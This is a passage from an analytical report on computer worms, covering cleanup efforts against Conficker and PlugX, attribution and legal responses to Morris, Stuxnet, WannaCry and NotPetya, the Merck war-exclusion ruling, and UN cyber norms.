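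The blocking made the infected machines harder to use, but nobody knows whether it prevented an attack. The members of the group considered it a success because the author never regained full control of the machines or used them for a major attack. But the Rendon Group based its study on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft. Halstead and Righetti attribute the author's restraint to fear of prosecution, and the Rendon Group itself notes that the author did not seem to have tried very hard.

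The group's methods fit what Slayton and Clarke found. Most of its core members already knew each other, and ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* names trust as critical to their cooperation. This let them move fast but also left people out. One researcher who joined late said nobody had invited his team. The research institute SRI published an important analysis of the worm before any of its staff belonged to the group. The US government contributed little, and President Obama later criticised its "disorganized response".

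Nobody had given the group authority to take addresses away from their owners, either. Registries shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake, though they soon restored them. One address on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it to avoid a flood of traffic from infected machines.

The members saw cleanup as their biggest failure. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still had an early version of the worm, many of them in countries where unlicensed copies of Windows were common and owners seldom installed patches. The group could count these machines because they were contacting servers it controlled. But it could not order them to delete the worm, because the worm's author had used encryption to stop anyone who registered an address from taking control of the machines.

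Blocking the addresses also made it harder for the author to recall the worm. It kept copying itself without instructions. In May 2009, Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that owners had already cleaned.

### Cleaning other people's computers

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Within days an unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, to clean infected machines without asking their owners. Welchia got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

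Welchia did a lot of harm. Each copy searched for machines to repair by sending test messages to large numbers of addresses, and on networks with many infected machines this traffic crowded out everything else. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy's internal network. It also restarted machines without warning and gave administrators no chance to test whether the patch would break other software.

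Better programming could have reduced the traffic, but any worm meant to overtake another has to find vulnerable machines at least as quickly, so it needs to do a similar amount of searching. Its author also faces all the difficulties of control that the first worm's author did. The network was probably lucky in 1988 that Morris dropped his idea of a second worm.

A safer method is to wait for infected machines to make contact and send the removal order only to them. The French security company Sekoia had the chance to do this with a variant of PlugX, a spying program that lets its operator control a computer remotely. This variant also copied itself to USB drives, which let it reach computers with no network connection. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos reported outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Researchers often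 link the worm to Mustang Panda, a Chinese hacking group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

All known copies of the PlugX worm contacted a single internet address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how Sekoia took over that address in September 2023, when the worm's operators no longer controlled it but it was still spreading. Over the next six months, machines at about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries made contact, 90,000 to 100,000 of them on any one day. The 2.5 million figure probably overstates the number of infections, because a single laptop can appear under many addresses.

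The abandoned worm was also dangerous because other people might use it. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, anyone who owned the address or could intercept its traffic could send any command to the infected machines. Sekoia found that one possible command made the program delete itself.

The company was worried about the law, so it did not send that command on its own authority, The Record reported. Most countries make it a crime to alter a computer without permission, and wanting only to remove malware is not necessarily a defence. A court or police force can authorise a removal within its own country, but its permission normally has no force abroad, so the legality of removing a worm from 170 countries depends on 170 sets of laws. A removal command that works on most machines may also crash a few, and nobody outside can tell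 whether one of those is running something important.

Sekoia let each country's police and emergency response team decide whether to remove the malware from machines there, which it called "sovereign disinfection". States had already endorsed a voluntary UN norm on helping each other with such incidents, but it could not authorise Sekoia, a French company, to change software in Nigeria. Sekoia offered governments its records of infected machines on their territory and built a portal where they could start the removal.

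Infosecurity Magazine reports that 34 countries asked for the records, 22 were interested in removing the worm and ten went ahead, with Sekoia's system sending 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses. That is about eleven per address, perhaps because many machines shared a connection or caught the worm again. In France, where the Paris prosecutor had opened an investigation, the worm was on several thousand machines, according to Security Affairs. The FBI then removed PlugX from thousands of computers in the United States (Schneier, January 2025, *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*).

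Ten countries out of 170 is a small share, but it may understate what the campaign achieved. About 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of the infections, so the campaign's effect depends heavily on how many of those were among the ten. The removal was also incomplete where it took place. The command did not reach computers without an internet connection, and SecurityWeek points out that it left the worm on any USB drive not plugged in at the time. Sekoia had a more thorough method that would also have cleaned connected drives, but it required running new code on the owners' machines, and the campaign mostly used the simpler command.

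PlugX was unusually easy to stop and remove because it relied on one address, its operators had abandoned it, and it had a built-in command to delete itself that anyone could send. Even so, the American operation did not finish until January 2025, about 16 months after Sekoia took over the address.

### Why large worms became rare

Judged by emergency response alone, the record looks poor. Teams took years to organise, and the largest coalition they formed left millions of machines infected. But large worms became much less common, and software companies probably deserve more credit for this than the response teams.

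Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms from researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of costly cyberattacks between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen of them appeared in just six years.

| Period | Major worms | Worms per year | Who released them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 13 | 2.2 | Individual hackers in three cases and possibly five more; an organised group in one; unknown in four |
| 2005–2023 | 4 | 0.2 | Organised groups in two cases (Storm Worm and Conficker); North Korea; Russia |

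They attribute the change to better security. Ten of the 13 early worms spread wholly or partly by email. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that by the following year stopped more than 90% of unwanted email, and Google now claims to stop over 99.9%. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it made patching the default on Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

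The growth equation for Code Red gives an idea of how much difference this could make. For a worm that tries random addresses, the initial growth rate K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If the unpatched share falls from 95% to 10%, Code Red's K of 1.8 an hour becomes

1.8 × 10/95 = 0.19,

and the doubling time goes from 23 minutes to more than three and a half hours. Defenders would then have days rather than hours. This holds only if the patch comes out before the worm does, so it would not help against a worm that used a zero-day.

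Writing a successful worm also seems to have become harder. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000, and Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that one person could have written it in two weeks, and the 2004 worm Sasser in two months. They think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year's work by people with the skills of a state agency. The average effort behind malicious programs of all kinds rose from about one month to ten between 2000 and 2018, though some of that increase may reflect more ambitious attackers rather than better defences.

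The dataset has serious weaknesses, many of which Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. Johansmeyer included a worm if it hit a "significant" number of companies, a term he did not define precisely, and if a public source put the damage above $800 million. Nobody can verify those damage figures. The dataset lists the cost of MyDoom, a 2004 worm, as $67 billion, several times the best estimate for NotPetya. Many of the figures come from news sites, company blogs and consultancies, some of which may have gained from exaggerating.

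Halstead and Righetti reply that they have found no reason to think the exaggeration changed over time. If it did not, the downward trend would still hold. This is the weakest step in their argument. Worms were big news in the early 2000s, and if consultancies inflated figures more readily then, more of the early worms would have passed the $800 million threshold. The counts of infected machines are better evidence because they do not depend on cost estimates. At least six of the early worms reportedly infected more than a million computers.

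Halstead and Righetti also firmly attribute only three of the 13 worms to individuals, so the table is less clear about who released the early ones than the usual story of teenage hackers suggests. Changing motives might explain part of the decline too. Storm Worm and Conficker were built to make money, and criminals who rent out infected machines have good reason to avoid the attention that a spectacular outbreak brings. The prosecution of several people who wrote early worms may also have discouraged others.

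The 2017 leak of the NSA's tools offers a partial test of whether lower-skilled attackers had lacked only a good enough exploit. If so, the leak should have produced a wave of amateur worms, because anyone could download EternalBlue. Instead, the only major ones came from governments. Few amateurs may still have wanted to release a worm, or routine patching may have been working, since many machines already had Microsoft's fix. The evidence does not show which mattered more.

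The decline is probably real, and filtering and patching are the most likely main causes. Both avoid most of the difficulties that slowed the removal of PlugX. An owner who accepts automatic updates has given the software's maker advance permission to change the computer, whichever country it is in, and the maker does not need to find the machine or ask a prosecutor. Automatic updating depends on the maker keeping its update servers secure, which the developer of M.E.Doc failed to do.

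## Who released it and who answers for the damage

The Conficker Working Group blocked the worm's addresses without knowing who had written it. But punishing a worm's maker, claiming compensation or telling a government to stop requires knowing who was responsible. Attribution, the process of establishing who made or released a program, can end in a technical finding, a political accusation or a court judgment. These rest on different evidence, and evidence that convinces a security company may be far too weak for a court.

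### What each kind of attribution rests on

Technical attribution starts with the clues attackers leave behind. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study that Microsoft paid for, lists the usual ones: text inside the malware, when it was compiled, the servers that controlled it, and code reused from earlier attacks. Small habits can also help. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 wrote "fandation" for "foundation" and "alreay" for "already", and the same misspellings in another program would suggest the same author. One attack seldom provides enough evidence, so investigators follow a group for years.

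Anyone with the samples and the skill can repeat much of this work, as Kaspersky did with Symantec's analysis of Stuxnet. But analysts usually identify a group rather than a person or a government, and each company makes up its own name for the group. Different companies have called one Russian group APT28, Sofacy, Strontium and Fancy Bear.

Attackers can also plant false clues. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and filled its social media accounts with Islamic State propaganda. Most people blamed Islamic State, but by June the security company FireEye had traced the attack to APT28, using the servers, the malicious code and its timestamps. Another group left Arabic text, Hindi characters and a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer. Faking years of servers and code takes more work than planting a slogan, so a long record is harder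 to forge than any single clue. Davis and colleagues warn that if investigators came to rely mainly on one kind of clue, skilled attackers would learn to fake it.

Political attribution is a government's public statement that another state is responsible. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* shows how it builds on technical attribution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible", which the UK government later defined as a probability of 95% or more. Ministers then combined this assessment with "the broader context" and judged that the Kremlin was responsible. That second step depends on who commands whom, who stood to gain, and what informants and intercepted messages reveal, very little of which outsiders can check.

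Legal attribution needs a tribunal, a standard of proof and an opponent who can contest the evidence. An indictment is only an accusation, which prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt at trial. In a dispute between states, the tribunal must decide whether the hackers' acts count as acts of their government. This is fairly clear if the hackers are serving officers, but much less clear if the government encouraged or tolerated them. Lawyers are still working out how the general rules apply. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for a group of Chinese and European experts. No international court has ruled on Stuxnet, WannaCry or NotPetya.

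### Four worms, four answers

Morris was easy to identify. The New York Times named him on 5 November 1988, three days after the release, because a friend had accidentally revealed his initials to one of its reporters. By the time of his appeal, nobody disputed that he had written and released the worm.

Stuxnet's code gave much weaker evidence of who made it. It contained the word "myrtus", which some analysts read as a biblical allusion pointing to Israel and others as "my RTUs" (remote terminal units, a kind of industrial equipment). Farwell and Rohozinski thought in early 2011 that fragments of code and personal connections pointed to Russian programmers working in a grey market. They also suggested that the makers had used existing components partly to hide the worm's origin. If the officials who spoke to Sanger in 2012 were right, the Russian links showed at most where some of the code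 came from.

The case against the United States and Israel is strong, based on motive, the resources the worm required and those leaks. Still, no government has officially accepted responsibility. Iran didn't press the matter as hard as it might have, and it weakened its position to demand compensation by playing down the damage. Its communications minister first called the damage "not serious", and President Ahmadinejad later admitted only that the worm had affected a limited number of centrifuges.

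Within weeks of the WannaCry attack, security companies found links to Lazarus, a hacking group associated with North Korea. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, and North Korea denied it. Russia had meanwhile blamed the United States for creating EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used to spread, without accusing it of writing the worm itself. The complaint had some force, since the NSA had written EternalBlue and then lost it. No court has held the agency liable for the damage.

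Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the United States and Australia made similar accusations. Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* that the White House threatened "international consequences". In its statement, Britain called the release "reckless" and the malware's design "indiscriminate", and acknowledged that Russian businesses were among the victims.

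Russia rejected the accusations. According to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018), the president's spokesman called them groundless, and the embassy in London complained that Britain had shown no evidence. The embassy added that Russia's foreign minister had proposed talks between experts in December 2017 and received no reply. It argued that Britain would have accepted the offer if it had proof.

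### Why governments hold back evidence

The embassy was right that the British statement contained no technical evidence. Davis and colleagues found this to be normal. Governments usually withhold evidence because publishing it would reveal how they got it. If the proof is an intercepted conversation, for example, the people who held it will change how they talk. Governments may also avoid naming a culprit because doing so brings pressure to respond, which even powerful states find difficult. When hackers stole the personnel records of 21.5 million US government employees, most observers thought China was responsible, but by 2017 the government had still not formally accused it.

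Chinese officials have raised a different objection. In 2013 the American company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unprofessional, and its defence ministry said the report lacked technical proof, since anyone can steal an internet address. Mandiant had published more than 3,000 technical indicators, described the buildings involved and identified three people. But Jeffrey Carr, who ran an American security company, also thought Mandiant had failed to rule out other culprits or planted clues.

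Chinese officials have even suggested that attributing cyberattacks is almost impossible. That position has become harder to defend, because China now makes attributions of its own. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees as suspects in cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. The disagreement over attribution has also harmed US-China relations, according to a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai research institute.

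The complaint about secrecy is fair up to a point. If governments publish only their conclusions, people can judge them only by how much they trust the government. Davis and colleagues think this is a serious weakness, and ORF America, a think tank, also wants governments to explain their evidence. But Russia's proposed remedy, private talks, would not have helped the public much, because it would have shown the evidence to the accused while everyone else still had to take one side's word.

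ESET and others published evidence linking NotPetya to Sandworm's earlier programs, which outsiders can check. Outsiders mostly have to take Sandworm's link to the GRU on trust. Agreement among several governments is weaker evidence than it seems, because close allies often share intelligence and may all be relying on the same source.

### The Morris conviction

Morris had been identified and was in the United States, and a 1986 federal law seemed to apply. It punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented its use, causing losses of at least $1,000. A jury convicted him. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access.

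In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled against Morris. The judges noted that the 1984 version of the law had used the word "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. The judges concluded that the law required intent only for the access.

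Morris had reasonable arguments. A Senate report had described the new offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" other people's data. He also pointed out that other parts of the law stated a mental requirement twice only because the requirement differed for each element. The judges called this explanation plausible, but it did not account for the 1984 version of the law, which used the same word both times.

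Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he was allowed, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges answered that he had used sendmail and finger to break in rather than for their intended purpose, and that the worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

The court accepted that Morris had not wanted the overload and had underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. Its summary of the facts also supports Spafford's guess that the one-in-seven rule was a defence against impostors. None of this affected his guilt. He was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, although dealing with the worm had cost some individual sites more than $53,000.

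In 1996 a second appeals court took the same view of a later version of the law, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr notes. But Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Morris, described a gap in a law based on unauthorised access. He explained at a discussion published by the National Academies that a person with permission to use a computer could upload a virus to it, intending to destroy everything, and might escape conviction because the access was authorised.

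Congress later rewrote the provision. The version in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program and intentionally cause damage, with or without permission to use the computer. It is also an offence to break in intentionally and cause damage recklessly, or to break in intentionally and cause damage and loss without being reckless. Morris would probably face one of these last two charges under the current law.

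### Sanctions and charges against people out of reach

A U.S. court could sentence Morris because he was in the United States, but the people accused over NotPetya are in Russia. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455, known as Sandworm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), four of them had written parts of NotPetya. Prosecutors put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, which lost the use of its most important medical computer systems for about a week.

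The charges included wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and intentional damage to protected computers, which normally carries up to ten. No arrest or trial is publicly known. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and in 2022 the US State Department was offering up to $10 million for information about the six. Davis and colleagues had already noted that earlier indictments of foreign officials raised doubts about what such cases achieved. This indictment did publicly name the accused and describe their roles, and it makes foreign travel risky for them. But no defence lawyer has challenged the evidence in court, and all six are legally presumed innocent.

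Three months earlier, the European Union had imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks. It froze the assets of six people and three organisations over WannaCry, NotPetya and two other operations, and banned the six people from entering the EU. Those sanctioned included the GRU and a North Korean company (Associated Press, 2020). But the EU's diplomatic service insisted that sanctions are distinct from attributing responsibility to a state (EEAS, *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*, 2020). The EU could therefore punish Russian officers for an attack without formally blaming Russia.

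What became of these sanctions can be worked out from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, which records each addition to the list.

| Date | People added | Organisations added | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 | 3 | WannaCry, NotPetya and two other operations |
| October 2020 | 2 | 1 | Attack on the German parliament in 2015 |
| June 2024 | 6 | 0 | Attacks on infrastructure and government systems |
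| January 2025 | 3 | 0 | Attacks on Estonia in 2020 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 3 | Attacks linked to Chinese and Iranian companies |
| July 2026 | 9 | 4 | Russian attacks on EU countries |

By March 2026 the EU had added 19 people and seven organisations to its cyber sanctions list. Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* gives the same totals for May 2026, when the EU renewed the sanctions for another year. Apparently nobody has come off the list, so the measures over NotPetya are still in force six years on.

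There is little sign that the sanctions changed Russia's behaviour. A draft of new listings by the Council of the EU (2026) links a hacker group accused of attacks on essential services to the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, generally taken to be another name for Unit 74455. The unit evidently didn't stop, though we can't know what it would have done without the sanctions. The EU has also become more willing to accuse states openly. With the July 2026 sanctions, it blamed a branch of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for spying in France and Germany and for sabotage against Polish power plants, according to European Pravda's *EU exposes multi-year Russian cyber campaign* (2026).

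None of these measures paid for a single ruined computer. For compensation, the victims turned to their insurers.

### Was NotPetya an act of war?

NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 eventually. The company claimed over $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), about twice the $670 million in Crosignani's study of company reports. Merck's 26 policies covered "all risks" of damage to its property, expressly including damage to data. But each excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents.

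Most of the insurers gave that as their reason for refusing to pay. Their consultants had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers admitted that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. Eight of them, with almost $700 million at stake, took the question to an appeals court.

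In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court rejected the argument. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly because insurers write them and could have written them more clearly. The judges held that this exclusion required military action. Insurers had used similar wording since the 1950s, and no court had applied it to anything like a cyberattack. The trial judge had also said that the insurers knew such attacks were becoming more common but had not changed the wording.

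Merck disputed that Russia was responsible, but the courts let its claim for hundreds of millions of dollars go forward without deciding who had caused the loss. They read the exclusion as not applying to the attack, whether a government or a private person was behind it.

The weakest part of the ruling is its description of the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, and if the accusing governments are right, a military unit launched NotPetya against it. In an older case the judges discussed, a burning flare dropped from an aircraft during the Vietnam War drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and set it on fire. The court applied the war exclusion because the flare had been part of a military operation, even though nobody had aimed at the plant. An insurer could make much the same argument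 about a worm that spread from Kyiv to New Jersey. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. By then the industry was rewriting its war exclusions. An exclusion that names state-backed cyberattacks would close the gap Merck relied on. But whether insurers had to pay would then depend on proving who was behind an attack, which the New Jersey judges did not have to decide.

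### Proposals for an independent investigator

Somebody else could investigate if governments won't show their evidence and courts seldom hear it. In 2014 a group writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed an international council that would agree on who was responsible for attacks and settle disputes between states. In 2017 Microsoft proposed an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

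In a RAND study of the same year, Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments altogether. They gave three reasons: governments rely on evidence they will not publish, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer investigators away from their own operations. The consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research institutes around the world. Small teams would investigate major attacks at the victims' request, while other members tried to find fault with their conclusions. The consortium would publish its evidence, state how confident it was in its findings, and leave punishment to others.

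The Internet Governance Project, a research group, compared this to the reasons for running the internet independently of governments. Examples outside computing are also encouraging. International investigators published technical evidence on the sinking of a South Korean warship in 2010 and the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, but the evidence persuaded most other people.

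Such a consortium could hardly have identified Morris any faster. To investigate Stuxnet, it would have needed a request from Iran, which was busy minimising the damage. Its analysts would probably have traced the infections to five companies in Iran, as Symantec did, without finding the culprit. Identifying the United States and Israel depended on officials talking to a journalist. The consortium might have done better with NotPetya, because many victims wanted answers and private researchers had already connected it to Sandworm. Even then, tying the group to a particular military unit may have required secret intelligence. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases would require such intelligence, and they propose that the consortium say so when that happens.

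The consortium's independence would also be questionable. The study suggests Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and Huawei as possible members. Critics have accused Kaspersky of overlooking Russian attacks, and the CIA's investment fund helped finance FireEye. A varied membership might balance these loyalties, but it might also keep members from agreeing on the most important cases.

None of these bodies has official standing. The Atlantic Council's version would need governments to agree on its powers, and they disagree about whether they want a treaty on cyberattacks at all. UN negotiations have not produced an investigator either. RAND's consortium was designed to rely on its reputation instead of government agreement, but it could not require governments to give it evidence or courts to accept its findings. In 2023, the Stimson Center's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* was still calling for new ways to strengthen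 attribution. A 2025 Stimson Center report stressed that companies can help with the technical work but only governments can impose sanctions.

### Harm that nobody intended

Even when the maker is known, the law must still deal with damage the maker never meant to cause. American criminal law can punish someone who breaks into computers on purpose and does more harm than planned, as Morris did. It would arguably cover Stuxnet's makers too, for Chevron's clean-up costs, if anyone could bring them to court. Even the charge of intentional damage fits NotPetya's makers, since they built it to destroy data on any computer it reached, although they probably did not choose most of the foreign victims.

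Laws against unauthorised access depend on somebody having meant to break in. Shoch and Hupp crashed about 100 computers at Xerox, but such a law would not have applied to them because they had permission to use the machines and did not want to harm any of them. It would also be hard to apply to a developer whose program broke into a computer when the developer neither wanted nor expected it to. Negligence claims fit these cases better because they depend on whether the harm was foreseeable and the precautions were adequate.

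A related problem is that insurance may not cover bystanders. One clause in Merck's policies covered computer failures only if they resulted from a malicious act "directed at" the company. If Merck was a bystander, NotPetya was arguably directed at someone else. Merck could also rely on a broader clause covering damaged data, but a victim whose policy had only the narrow clause might recover nothing because the attacker had lost control of the malware.

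Governments have even less basis for holding each other responsible. Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty and of releasing NotPetya recklessly, but did not say that recklessness towards the other 60 or so countries had broken international law. Sanctions and indictments are meant to deter deliberate attacks. They could also deter people from releasing a worm without adequate limits, but only if governments made careless release an offence in itself, whatever the target.

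## Voluntary UN norms and the lack of a control body

In 1998 Russia proposed that the United Nations draw up rules on "information weapons". After more than two decades of talks, governments have agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which are rules of conduct that states endorse but are not legally bound to follow. The norms mostly concern deliberate attacks, and none deals directly with a program that escapes its maker. There is also no control body, an international organisation with authority to inspect cyberweapons, investigate an outbreak or order a government to end one.

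### How states arrived at the norms

*Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, Lin's 2016 chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how Russia, in the early talks, wanted states to agree on principles first and turn them into a binding instrument later. Russia was the only sponsor of its yearly resolution until 2006, when China and seven other states joined as sponsors.

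The General Assembly gave the subject to a series of small groups of government experts, who could issue a report only if every member agreed. There have been six groups since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Four of them issued reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies to what states do with computers. The 2015 group, with experts from 20 countries including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, wrote the eleven norms. On 23 December 2015, the day Sandworm caused its first blackout in Ukraine, the General Assembly called by consensus on all members to be guided by the norms.

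The next group ended its work without a report on 23 June 2017, four days before NotPetya. Its members disagreed about whether to state how the law on self-defence, armed conflict and countermeasures applies to cyberattacks. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Cuba objected that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield. The American envoy replied that the states refusing to affirm these rules seemed to want to act without limits.

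The experts' failure to agree on a report is only weakly linked to the attack that followed, despite the timing. The 2015 norms still stood, and the experts had disagreed mainly about how a victim may respond. An agreed report might have made it easier for Ukraine's allies to state which rule Russia had broken, but it would hardly have stopped an operation that Sandworm had been preparing for months.

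In 2018 the talks split, with Russia sponsoring a working group open to every UN member and the United States sponsoring another small expert group. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021, and the experts added a commentary on each norm. A second open working group met from 2021 to July 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed the forum without a vote on 1 December 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*.

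### What the norms cover

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) sets out the norms and states that they do not restrict anything international law otherwise allows.

| Subject | What states should do | Bearing on an escaped worm |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Work together on security and prevent practices acknowledged to be harmful | Relevant, but very general |
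| Judging incidents | Consider all relevant information, including the context and the difficulty of attribution | Could keep a victim from mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Use of territory | Not knowingly let others use it for internationally wrongful acts | Applies only once the state knows |
| Crime and terrorism | Share information, help each other and prosecute offenders | Applies to worms released by criminals |
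| Human rights | Respect privacy and free expression online | Very little |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Not carry out or knowingly support unlawful activity that intentionally damages it or otherwise impairs it | Clear for deliberate damage, doubtful for bystanders |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | Protect their own | Applies whatever the cause |
| Assistance | Respond to appropriate requests for help, and to requests to curb malicious activity coming from their territory | Applies once an outbreak has begun |
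| Supply chains and tools | Help keep products trustworthy and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Applies to hijacked updates and stolen exploits |
| Software flaws | Encourage responsible reporting and share remedies | Applies before an outbreak |
| Emergency response teams | Not act to harm another state's teams, or use their own for attacks | Accidental infection probably falls outside |

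The word "knowingly" limits the norm on territory. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) says that a government that knows of a wrongful act from its territory, or has been told of one in good faith by another state, should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it. The government does not have to monitor everything on its networks, and an attack from its territory does not in itself make it responsible. These limits are sensible, since no government could watch every computer in the country, but they mean that a state whose territory is the source of an outbreak is not expected to act until it knows or has been told about the outbreak.

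The procedure is also far too slow for a worm like NotPetya. The victim should notify the other state, which should acknowledge the message, without necessarily agreeing with it, and help establish whether anyone has committed a wrongful act.

An act is "internationally wrongful" only if it is attributable to a state and breaches that state's legal obligations. The release of a worm by a student acting alone, as Morris was, would not normally qualify.

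It is unclear how far the norm on attacking critical infrastructure depends on intent. It covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it. The judges in the Morris case faced a similar question about which parts of a sentence "intentionally" applied to. The norm excludes accidents if "intentionally" applies to both verbs, but if it applies only to "damages", the norm could still cover a state that impairs a hospital by accident. The 2021 commentary repeats the phrase without resolving this. On either reading, the activity must also be contrary to the state's obligations under international law, and states disagree about whether carelessness alone breaches any of them.

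The norm has clear gaps when applied to the worms. It covers NotPetya's main attack, because Sandworm meant to wreck computers at Ukrainian banks and other essential services. The American hospitals that NotPetya also disabled are covered only if the broader reading is right. Stuxnet came before the norms, but its deliberate damage at Natanz might count, since each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. However, the norm is about services to the public, which a uranium enrichment plant does not obviously provide. Stuxnet's tens of thousands of infections elsewhere would not count, because they apparently impaired no critical infrastructure.

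Lin adds that the norm does not define critical infrastructure or set a minimum level of damage. Official US categories of critical infrastructure cover well over half of the American economy. Lin thinks the vagueness almost certainly reflects differing ideas of what the norm would mean in practice.

No norm calls for states to limit how their own programs spread, to test them or to make sure they can stop them. The closest thing is a recommendation in the 2021 commentary, in which the experts encouraged governments to put any operation that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure under comprehensive review and oversight. That wording does not depend on intent, so it would cover a worm that might escape, but it leaves each government to review its own operations.

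States had a more direct model in the norms Microsoft had proposed, which Lin reproduces. In two of them, Microsoft asked governments to ensure that any cyberweapons they develop are "limited, precise, and not reusable", and to limit their operations to avoid causing a "mass event". Microsoft had a commercial interest in these rules, since attacks through its software drive customers away, but the rules address copying and reach, which the UN norms do not.

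### The norms that could still help

Three of the UN norms, on assistance, software flaws and malicious tools, could reduce the harm from an escaped worm without anyone having to prove intent.

Under one of the norms, a government whose power grid or hospitals are under attack can ask other states for help, and they should offer whatever they reasonably can. The 2021 experts suggested standard forms for making and answering such requests. The norm also covers requests to curb malicious activity coming from a state's territory, which could include cleaning infected computers there. But it applies only to "malicious" acts against critical infrastructure, so it would not have covered most of the machines that Conficker and PlugX infected. A state that helps also does not have to achieve any particular result.

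The norm on software flaws applies before an outbreak. If Microsoft had known about the flaw behind EternalBlue years earlier, far more computers would have had the patch by 2017. But the norm is only that states should encourage responsible reporting, not that they should report the flaws their own spies find. In April 2014 the White House's cybersecurity coordinator wrote that disclosing a newly discovered flaw was clearly in the national interest in most cases. By then the NSA was probably keeping the EternalBlue flaw to itself. The 2021 commentary goes slightly further than the norm, suggesting that states set up impartial rules for deciding what to do with flaws, restrict the trade in them and protect researchers who find them.

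States should also "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques" (ICT stands for information and communications technology). This norm fits the theft of the NSA's exploits best, because a government that builds such tools and fails to guard them is a source of proliferation. Yet the commentary on the norm deals mostly with what governments should require of companies, and does not mention how governments should secure their own stockpiles.

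In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states worried that the spread of intrusion tools could cause "unintentional escalation". They also insisted that such tools could have lawful uses and that measures against the trade should not keep states from getting them. Ten years after experts wrote the norms, states were still working on a voluntary checklist for carrying them out.

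### What the Global Mechanism can and cannot do

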